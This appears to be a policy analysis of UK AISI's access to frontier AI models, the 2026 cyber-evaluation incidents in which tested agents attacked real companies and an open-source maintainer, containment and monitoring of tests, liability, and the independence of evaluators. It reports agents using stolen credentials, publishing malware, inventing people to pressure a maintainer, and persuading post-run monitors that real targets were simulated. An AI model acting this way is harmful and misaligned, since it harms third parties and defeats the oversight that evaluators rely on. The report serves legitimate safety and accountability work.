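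Narayan's example was of limited use, because Gemini is Google's model and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not name all the models that AISI was testing, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express noted. When reporters asked whether the new position would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

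Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it does not measure how long AISI went without models. Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's involvement 23 days before the Politico story.

By December 2026 AISI had regained extensive access to OpenAI's models, or had never fully lost it, since it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off. Narayan's statement shows that it also had Google's latest model. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI said it would run further tests with other companies' models, but it is unclear whether AISI ever received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

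### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Neither Anthropic nor the White House could have kept AISI from testing such a model after its release. An evaluator can also remove the safeguards, repeat a test as often as it likes and keep its tasks secret without asking the developer.

Tests of models with downloadable weights usually come too late to affect the release. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back or add safeguards to the copies already in use. Evaluators can still warn defenders about the model, but they can influence the launch only if the developer shares the model with them beforehand.

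In a 2026 comparison of open and closed models, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models from China, performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it narrowed even though the frontier was advancing quickly.

The size of the gap with closed models depends on the tests. GLM-5.2 kept up with closed models on Irregular's limited tasks but not on its longer scenarios. Measuring the gap as a single number of months can hide this kind of weakness.

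AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. Because its weights were open, the two institutes could compare results without first negotiating how an American company's unreleased model would reach a foreign government.

The gap is also one reason early access to closed models is valuable. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If open models followed four to seven months behind, one could have done the same between August and November, and nobody could have controlled who used it. AISI warned against using the figure for such forecasts, because open models might not repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even so, a government that first sees a capability in a closed model will probably have some months to prepare before the capability becomes freely available.

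### Goodwill or compulsion

The best argument for voluntary access is that it has produced fast and unusually detailed tests. In the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), ministers used AISI's findings on Mythos to warn companies a week after Anthropic announced the model. A regulator that had to demand the model, wait for a reply and perhaps defend its demand in court would have struggled to issue such a warning that quickly.

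Developers also have reasons to cooperate. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. A company that shares its model can fix such gaps before criminals find them. Developers have also trusted evaluators with systems that customers never see. In July 2026, AISI described attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own models, which would require close cooperation from a company to be useful.

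A law could require developers to provide a model, but it would be harder to require useful help. A company that resented the test could comply by handing over a slow or badly documented version. Lawmakers would also have to define the tests while testing methods are changing. The best models now solve most of the expert-level tasks that none could solve in early 2025, so a rule based on those tasks would already need rewriting.

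However, AISI has no recourse if a developer refuses access, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would require legislation. The September dispute also showed that good relations with developers don't guarantee access, because a company may want to cooperate while its own government asks it not to. In July a South Korean official told MLex that American influence over the release of models such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading national AI safety institutes.

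British ministers have so far shown little interest in making access compulsory. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark pointed to the existing regulators instead (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in a letter dated 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)).

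New powers might not have changed the outcome for Mythos 5.1, though. Britain could make early testing a condition of offering a model to British customers, but Anthropic had no British customers for this one. If the US government had gone further and required an export licence, as it did in June, Anthropic could not have obeyed a British order without breaking American law. A British law would be more useful against a company that wanted to sell in Britain but found testing inconvenient. The EU is in a stronger position because it has more legal power over developers and a larger market, but it would face the same problem with a model that never left the United States.

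Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more work that does not depend on early access, such as supporting British testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI developers are doing. This would make the institute less vulnerable to another dispute, but it would not replace the early warning that a pre-release test provides. As a smaller change, the government could publish, after each major launch, whether AISI had access to the model beforehand and for how long. This would not require companies to share anything, but Parliament would no longer have to rely on newspapers to find out that a test had not happened.

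## Containing the tests and answering for accidents

When a developer lets evaluators switch off a model's safeguards, it gives them a hacking tool that its customers can't get. The evaluators tell the model to attack a target, supply the software to do it, and let it work for hours without approving each command. A model that can reach only the test network can at worst spoil the test, but one that can reach the internet can attack people who have nothing to do with the evaluation.

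Some evaluators deliberately allow internet access because human attackers download tools and look up newly discovered flaws. A test that prevents this may understate what an agent could do for a criminal. Cyber tests also reward persistence and working around obstacles, as Anthropic notes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and evaluators run them thousands of times. An agent that can't find the intended route may keep looking until it finds one the evaluators didn't want it to take. In the summer of 2026 this happened in several organisations' tests, including the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

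### Layers of containment

Containment means the technical limits that keep a tested agent from acting outside the test environment. A sandbox separates the agent from the evaluator's own computers. Network controls limit which outside addresses it can reach, and the strictest block everything except the connection to the model. Evaluators can keep passwords and access keys outside the sandbox so the agent can't use them. They can also have a person or a program watch each run and stop it when the agent goes out of scope. Telling the agent what is in scope also helps if it follows instructions, though this isn't a technical limit.

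Several layers are safer than one, provided they don't fail together. Suppose the network controls fail in 1 run in 100, and the live monitor misses 1 in 100 of the agents that get out. If the two failures are unrelated, an agent will get past both in only 1 run in 10,000. But they may well be related. In tests that used Irregular's environments, models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. This was harmless while the network was closed, but when someone left it open by mistake, the statement gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

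Before the summer, RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, had drawn on 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, to match the kinds of access evaluators receive with the risks each creates. AISI had also found that a sandbox can leak information even if the agent never leaves it. In April 2026, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures.

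### AISI's incident of July 2026

In late July, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models 122 times in all. The developers' cyber classifiers (filters against misuse) were switched off, and the agents had internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

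Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 21 per cent of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 1 of Sol's 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave, because the runs affected each other. AISI could reset its ranges between runs, but not GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One agent left public messages there, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

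In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI (2026), Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had exposed and put attack material on a server open to the internet. The server set-up did not work. AISI found no real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects, and it acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm.

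AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had been acting out of scope since 25 July. The team found them through general security monitoring because the evaluation had no monitoring of its own.

AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. Before publication it notified GitHub, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left and warn the users the agents had contacted. Eastern Eye reports that AISI also told the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. The article wrongly describes the 122 runs as 122 AI systems, so its other details may also be wrong.

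AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and did not revisit that decision soon enough. It had listed the networks that the agents could attack, according to OpenAI, but had not told them how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. A supplier's solver might not catch such a mistake, because it shows only that the range works.

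Agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so mistakes in the prompt don't fully explain the behavior. AISI could not say when, or to what extent, Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI stressed that no agent had broken out of its sandbox. This is reassuring about AISI's other systems, but the agent reached the maintainer through a connection that AISI had opened.

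### Real companies in Irregular's tests

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also attacked real organisations during tests that used Irregular's environments. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas these developers believed the environments were closed. The table compares what the parties have disclosed about all four sets of tests.

| Models tested by or for | Who set up the environment | Who noticed | Who told the victims | What the developer or institute blamed |
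|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI | AISI's security team, 28 July | AISI, with GitHub's help, by 4 August | Its own choices and the agents' persistence |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Anthropic, in reviews in July and August | Anthropic, starting on 27 July | A misunderstanding with Irregular, and later also its models' behaviour |
| OpenAI | Irregular | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Unclear who, but by 4 August | A misconfiguration, and controls that had not kept up with the models |
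| Meta | Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | A misconfiguration by Irregular |

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs, six of which led to break-ins at three organisations. The company notified Irregular and tried to contact all three victims on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident happened in April, so at least one intrusion had gone unnoticed for about three months.

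The effects were more serious than in AISI's case. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database of real customer or business records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security firm, and then used that firm's credentials to gain further access. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

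In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth case, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as severe. Anthropic also says in its later assessment that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which it had not mentioned in its July account.

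The later assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because its prompts had said there was no internet access. It now thinks its models also reasoned in a biased way and were reckless. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

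Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented much of the harm from Opus 4.7, but they would be a weak defence against a model that explains away the evidence, as Mythos 5 did.

Less is known about the other two companies' cases. OpenAI said its model exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials for that site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data. Meta said its model exploited a flaw in a third-party service after a mistake by Irregular gave the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity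 Testing* cites a source who said the model also changed the victim's internal systems, which Meta's statement did not mention.

On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Meta's chief executive when the company had detected the activity and when it had told the victims. Blunt Rochester (2026) also asked whether anyone at Meta had been watching the tests live, and who could approve running a model with fewer safeguards. She gave Meta until 7 September to answer. These are reasonable questions even if Irregular made the mistake, because Meta had allowed its model to run there without the usual protections.

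### Irregular's own account

Irregular published its account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later in August, after its customers had made their disclosures. It focuses on the fictional company whose name matched a real domain. Irregular attributes the match to "human oversight", saying that staff normally check such names but this domain was little known. The models had the correct target's internal addresses, and nobody told them to attack the outside site. Irregular says it disabled the evaluation, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties were notified.

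According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's count of six runs out of 141,006, about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with this, although it includes runs from other environments. A rate that low can still produce regular accidents. If 1 run in 20,000 goes wrong and a developer needs 5,000 runs before a launch, the chance of at least one accident is about 22 per cent. Twenty such launches would produce five accidents on average.

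Irregular also explains why monitoring is difficult. Ordinary security software looks for signs of an attack, but almost everything in a cyber test looks like one, so the monitor has to know which attacks are part of the exercise. Evaluations also have to be quick, typically taking 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time to read transcripts. These are good reasons for missing something subtle, but much weaker ones for not checking whether the network was closed, which a simple connection test could have shown before the first run.

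The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security specialists who found Irregular's account inadequate. The company had not said how many incidents there were, and had argued that they were not materially separate because they came from one evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also objected that outsiders could not verify anything in the post, since it had no dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes.

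Woodward's objection to the counting is convincing. Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, so it is hard to see how they could all have come from a single one. They did share the open internet connection, so by a single scenario Irregular may have meant the underlying error. The Record is less fair when it says that Irregular did not say whether the victims had been told. Irregular wrote in its post that it made sure they were, but not who told them or when.

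### Pauses and new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. By 31 August it had resumed its own tests and those by outside partners, under new conditions. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block the internet by default and check the configuration before every evaluation. Partners also have to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it isn't. Before testing begins, the model itself tries to break out of the sandbox under close human supervision.

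The prompt has to instruct the model on which targets and actions are allowed. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the model finds an open connection, while the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false. A monitor also has to watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic built a similar monitor for its own tests that blocks out-of-scope actions before they happen.

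Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught them. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. A monitor should therefore check independently where the traffic is going.

The pause in outside tests may also be one reason Anthropic excluded AISI from early testing of Mythos 5.1, but it doesn't explain why the company excluded every organisation outside the US.

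AISI stopped the related evaluations on 28 July and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Eastern Eye reports that AISI also suspended further testing of Mythos. In its incident report, AISI promised to allow internet access only when a test specifically justified it, and to extend to its ranges the detailed network controls it already used in other evaluations. It was also introducing live monitoring that could flag or block actions, and extra checks that each task was correctly described and could be solved in the intended way.

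On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. Network controls are probably the easiest part, since AISI already had them elsewhere. A live monitor is harder to get right because it has to let the agent attack the range while blocking similar attacks on anything outside it. AISI had also promised to audit past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed, and planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident, which suggests that the audit matters.

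The NCSC's support is partly for people who might be affected. AISI referred organisations to the agency's guidance on advanced AI and its free Early Warning service. An open-source maintainer can also follow good practice, but probably without a security team, and AISI's incident showed how much can depend on a single maintainer.

### How much realism a test needs

AISI gave agents internet access mainly so they could download tools. It could get much of the same benefit by putting copies of common tools inside the test network or allowing connections to a short list of sites. An approved site is still a risk if the agent can publish there, as the GitHub incident showed, so the controls have to limit what the agent can send as well as where it can connect. Closing the network also prevents an agent from cheating by searching for the solution online.

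Irregular argues that some tests still need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate the risk. This is a fair point for tests of how well an agent uses outside services, but it is less persuasive when the target and solution are both inside the range. Evaluators can reserve open access for the few tests that need it, run fewer of them, and have someone watch. Scores from closed tests will sometimes be too low, but evaluators can disclose that, while they can't undo an attack on a real company.

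Evaluators can also simulate the outside world, so that no real person or company can be harmed. AISI did this to measure how often models take harmful actions that nobody requested. The Next Web reported the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from somebody else. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

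The two percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol, but also with larger numbers of runs. With 48 runs each, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, so Astra was probably more willing or more able to carry out the attack. The completion rate alone can't distinguish willingness from ability, because it excludes failed attempts.

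In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. On the real internet, a model might behave better because it knows the target is real, or worse if it had behaved well in the simulation because it suspected a test. Simulations are useful for comparing models and trying out safeguards, but their rates should not be read as the chance of an accident in a live test.

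### Who should answer for the damage

Legal responsibility for these accidents is unsettled. The Record notes the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, but it was unclear in August whether any authority had opened an investigation. Criminal law is poorly suited to such accidents. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised, and an evaluator who believes the network is closed does not know this.

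A victim might have a better chance with a civil claim that the evaluator was careless. AISI described its settings as common practice at the time, which would be a reasonable defence for what happened in July 2026. It would be much less convincing for a later accident, now that AISI and Anthropic have both published what went wrong and how to prevent it.

Contracts could divide responsibility more precisely, but the parties have not published their terms. DSIT's published requirements for its two range contracts cover tasks, solvers and grading, but not containment or payment for damage. The full contracts may cover both. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees on scope, isolation, monitoring and incident notification with outside testers. Anthropic's new conditions already set many of these duties, but this also means a developer is setting rules for the bodies that examine it.

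It makes sense for each party to answer for what it controls. AISI runs its ranges on its own servers and decides whether to open the internet, so a supplier that only built the network should not be liable for that decision. Irregular, by contrast, provided the environment with the open connection and chose the company name that turned out to be real. Anthropic supplied the prompt and had access to the transcripts, so it could also have prevented or noticed the problem. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to improve its own checks, but it does not settle who should pay.

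A developer also has to answer for its model's behaviour, because only the developer can retrain it. But tests exist to discover bad behaviour, and developers may share fewer models if they are liable for whatever a test reveals. Liability could instead depend on what the developer knew and whether it told the evaluator. In earlier publications, Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness, so an evaluator could reasonably expect a specific warning before running such a model without safeguards.

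Victims should not have to work out which of these organisations made the mistake. The contract could name one organisation to warn them and pay for the damage, and let it recover the money from the others later. A small testing firm might not be able to afford this without insurance or the developer's backing, which would make tests more expensive. Senator Blunt Rochester wants federal rules on containment and disclosure instead of leaving both to the companies. Either approach should set a deadline for warning victims. Anthropic began contacting victims three days after identifying the incidents. When Blunt Rochester wrote, Meta had not publicly said whether or when anyone had contacted victims in its case.

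## Whether paid evaluators are independent

Irregular supplied the environments in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta attacked real organisations. It had earlier worked for DSIT, and it helped build AISI's advanced tasks. The British government relies on AISI for an outside check on AI developers, so it matters if a firm that builds AISI's tests also earns money from those developers. Nobody has shown that Irregular or any other supplier favoured a client or passed on a secret task, but outsiders would find it hard to rule out either.

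### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator is financially independent if its income does not depend on pleasing the company it tests. Owning shares in that company, doing other business with it or hoping for another contract weakens its independence.

An evaluator controls a test when it decides what to measure, which version of the model to test and which settings to use. Developers and would-be auditors disagree about how much control outsiders should have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm a developer's own tests or claims "where appropriate" (*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, would have auditors choose their own measures and criteria.

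An evaluator is free to publish if it can release an unwelcome finding without the company's permission. METR did not have this freedom when it first worked with developers. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. METR asked people not to call that work an audit.

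Cyber tests also need task separation, meaning that the people who train models never see the secret tasks. Models have already trained on some public tasks. In a chart published by Irregular, scores on Cybench rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. Some older models' scores in the chart were corrected downwards because of contaminated training data.

An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. For example, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for a study inside the company, but OpenAI decides what Transluce can see.

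### Who else the suppliers work for

Irregular says on its website that OpenAI and Anthropic use its evaluation suite and research to assess their models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic's account of the 2026 incidents confirms that it used Irregular's environments. DSIT's award notices document government contracts.

The evidence about SpecterOps is less complete. The company helped build The Last Ones and Zero Energy for AISI. It says leading AI developers trust its ranges as a "neutral, independently operated proving ground", but it doesn't name them, so the evidence that it works for them comes from its own marketing.

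Even if SpecterOps never sells AISI's ranges to a developer, it may use the same techniques in the ranges it does sell. A model trained on those ranges could then do better on AISI's without anyone leaking AISI's files.

### The argument for concern

The worry about these firms has four steps:

1. Few firms can build hard cyber tests for AI agents.
2. Some of them work for both developers and governments.
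3. A supplier has a commercial reason to keep both as clients.
4. A government's tests may therefore be biased towards a developer, or their contents may reach the people who train its models.

Firms are scarce for the hardest cyber tests but probably not for cyber tests in general. DSIT received 18 bids for its largest research contract, and DSIT's eight known contracts went to five suppliers. But when AISI wanted a harder range, it went back to SpecterOps. Few people have both broken into large company networks and studied how AI agents fail.

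Working for both sides also has benefits. Irregular says its work with developers gives it "early visibility" into how models are changing, and a supplier that had seen only last year's models could easily write tasks that are too simple. The joint study of token budgets is better evidence of this knowledge than Irregular's own claim, because AISI and Irregular found a similar pattern on separate private tasks. But the study does not show that a supplier needs to be paid by developers to have this knowledge, since AISI gets some of it from its own tests.

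The commercial incentive could push a supplier in either direction. It might want to please a developer with reassuring results, but a security firm also gets more work when AI looks dangerous. Defenders of paid evaluators can add that a firm caught leaking tasks would lose its government clients, though somebody would first have to catch it. Irregular's vague account of the 2026 incidents isn't very reassuring about whether anyone would.

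### What AISI can check for itself

AISI is well protected against a supplier that tries to favour one developer, because it runs the ranges on its own servers and uses them to test models from rival companies. A supplier can't change the scores after handing over a range, so it would have to build in an advantage for models that may not exist yet. AISI can also run the solvers and check the automated grades against the transcripts, which its work on cheating shows it reads closely.

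These checks are less useful against shared blind spots. If Irregular builds a developer's tests and some of AISI's, both sets may leave out the same kind of attack. Reassuring results from both would then be weaker evidence than they look. AISI could ask a different firm to check each set of tasks for anything the builder missed.

Leaks are the hardest problem to check, because running a task again doesn't show who else has seen it. AISI could check whether a model does suspiciously well on tasks from its developer's own supplier. Suppose the supplier built 10 of 21 expert tasks, and the model solves 8 of those but only 5 of the other 11. If the two groups are equally hard for the model, a gap at least this large in favour of the supplier's tasks would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time, so this check would detect only a large leak. New tasks of similar difficulty would give AISI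 a better comparison, but it would have to pay for them.

A developer that runs a supplier's tests on its own models can read the tasks in the transcripts. The supplier therefore has to keep its government work apart from its commercial work to prevent developers from seeing the government's tasks. Irregular keeps its environments private and publishes only combined results, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks it built for AISI resemble those it runs for developers.

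When AISI tests models on developers' servers, the developers may keep logs. A government that worries about leaks through Irregular or SpecterOps should worry at least as much about those logs.

### Government institutes under the same tests

AISI depends on ministers rather than developers for its budget, but ministers may also want AI companies to invest in the country. CAISI lost two directors within a few months in 2026, which shows how exposed a government evaluator can be to politics.

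AISI has considerable control over its tests, but only once a developer has given it the model. An institute that fears losing access might soften a report or delay it. There is no evidence that AISI has done so, but two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, described a similar pressure after investigating the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that their wish not to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report, but they stood by their findings.

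AISI's openness about its own accident in July 2026 is a reason to trust it, but the public can't tell how many bad results it has kept private.

Recruitment is another weak point, because AISI has hired from companies such as Google DeepMind. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. The Taskforce that became AISI is only about 42 months old, so anyone who joined directly from a developer would still have to declare that job under the same rule. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise AISI for attracting technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, but the pay gap also gives those staff a reason to return to industry. An institute with no one from the industry would probably run worse tests, so disclosure and limits on what former employees work on make more sense than a ban on hiring them.

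### Standards for disclosing conflicts

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The standard's checklist covers matters such as who controls the evaluator, who owns shares in it and where its staff work. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio have begun to use AEF-1.

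*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the checklist has large gaps. Its employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left one of those companies last month or has a job offer from one can answer no. During one METR assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the form correctly recorded no simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as the source, so METR seems to have told readers about the job discussions anyway. AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts, which ought to cover a job offer. A specific question would still be better, because people are poor judges of their own conflicts.

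The standard also does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire now assesses models at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Donations can also create conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, a post by Bak-Coleman (2026), describes how the forum's members share funders, board members and former industry staff. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers a more specific allegation, that METR's funding can be traced to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder with a stake in Anthropic. Protos did not verify the allegation. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in a foundation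 and bring him no personal benefit. His stake does not show that Anthropic shares paid for METR's work or changed its conclusions. METR reportedly refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts extensive free use of their models.

AEF-1 is aimed at organisations that evaluate models, so a firm that only builds tasks for AISI might never fill in the checklist. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), proposes a tougher rule for evaluators who work inside companies. These evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Irregular might meet the rule if a developer paid it only for evaluations. SpecterOps also sells security services and training, so it would break the rule if a developer bought a significant amount of those. DSIT could ask its suppliers the same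 questions before signing a contract.

Governments have so far worked more on the quality of evaluations than on who pays for them. Their international network finished its first guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026), and AISI expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. Canada's innovation department also wants evaluators to report uncertainty and limitations, but in *What information should AI evaluators share?* it lets them withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil a test. Secret tasks need this exception, but it would be safer if another evaluator could inspect the withheld details.

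### In-house teams, more suppliers and accreditation

AISI could avoid suppliers' conflicts of interest by building every test itself. It already builds some, but it used SpecterOps for Zero Energy, so doing everything in-house would probably mean fewer or weaker ranges. An easier precaution would be to change the passwords, flags and network layout after delivery, so that the supplier would still know the main ideas but not the exact version AISI runs.

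Using several suppliers makes AISI less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives more people access to secret tasks. If each of five suppliers had a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10 per cent. But if each had built a fifth of the suite, a leak from one supplier would spoil only its fifth. AISI could also compare scores on different suppliers' tasks, which it can't do if one firm builds them all. DSIT has already divided its contracts among several suppliers.

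Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for testing firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify those that meet them. An accreditor could inspect a firm's client list and internal barriers in confidence, so the firm would not have to publish them. The government has an £11 million fund for new ways of checking AI systems, but this certification was still a proposal in November 2026. An accreditor would need people who can judge a cyber range, and many people with that skill probably work for the firms it would assess.

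*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and AI companies, in either direction. Standard terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. These rules address pressure on the auditor, but cyber suppliers would need extra rules, such as separate teams for government and developer work and a ban on reusing tasks.

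### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

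Embedded evaluators, who work in the company's offices and on its computers, are meant to catch problems that appear before a model is ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That is a strong argument for more access, but embedded evaluators also have more to lose by annoying the company.

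In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first choice of evaluator. Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The two companies had already had a joint business group since December 2025, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter against such business ties on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. Faculty may have useful expertise, but if the joint group counts as significant business, Accenture does not meet the forum's condition.

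By November, both companies had agreed terms with non-profits. The terms differ considerably, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and two announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
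|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with limits on what they can see | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain their effect |
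| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce writes the report, but OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |

METR has the strongest terms. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, ten days before Anthropic announced the METR arrangement. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. The evaluators' public letter may have helped them negotiate, but the published accounts don't show what changed Anthropic's position.

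OpenAI's scheme is more limited than Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

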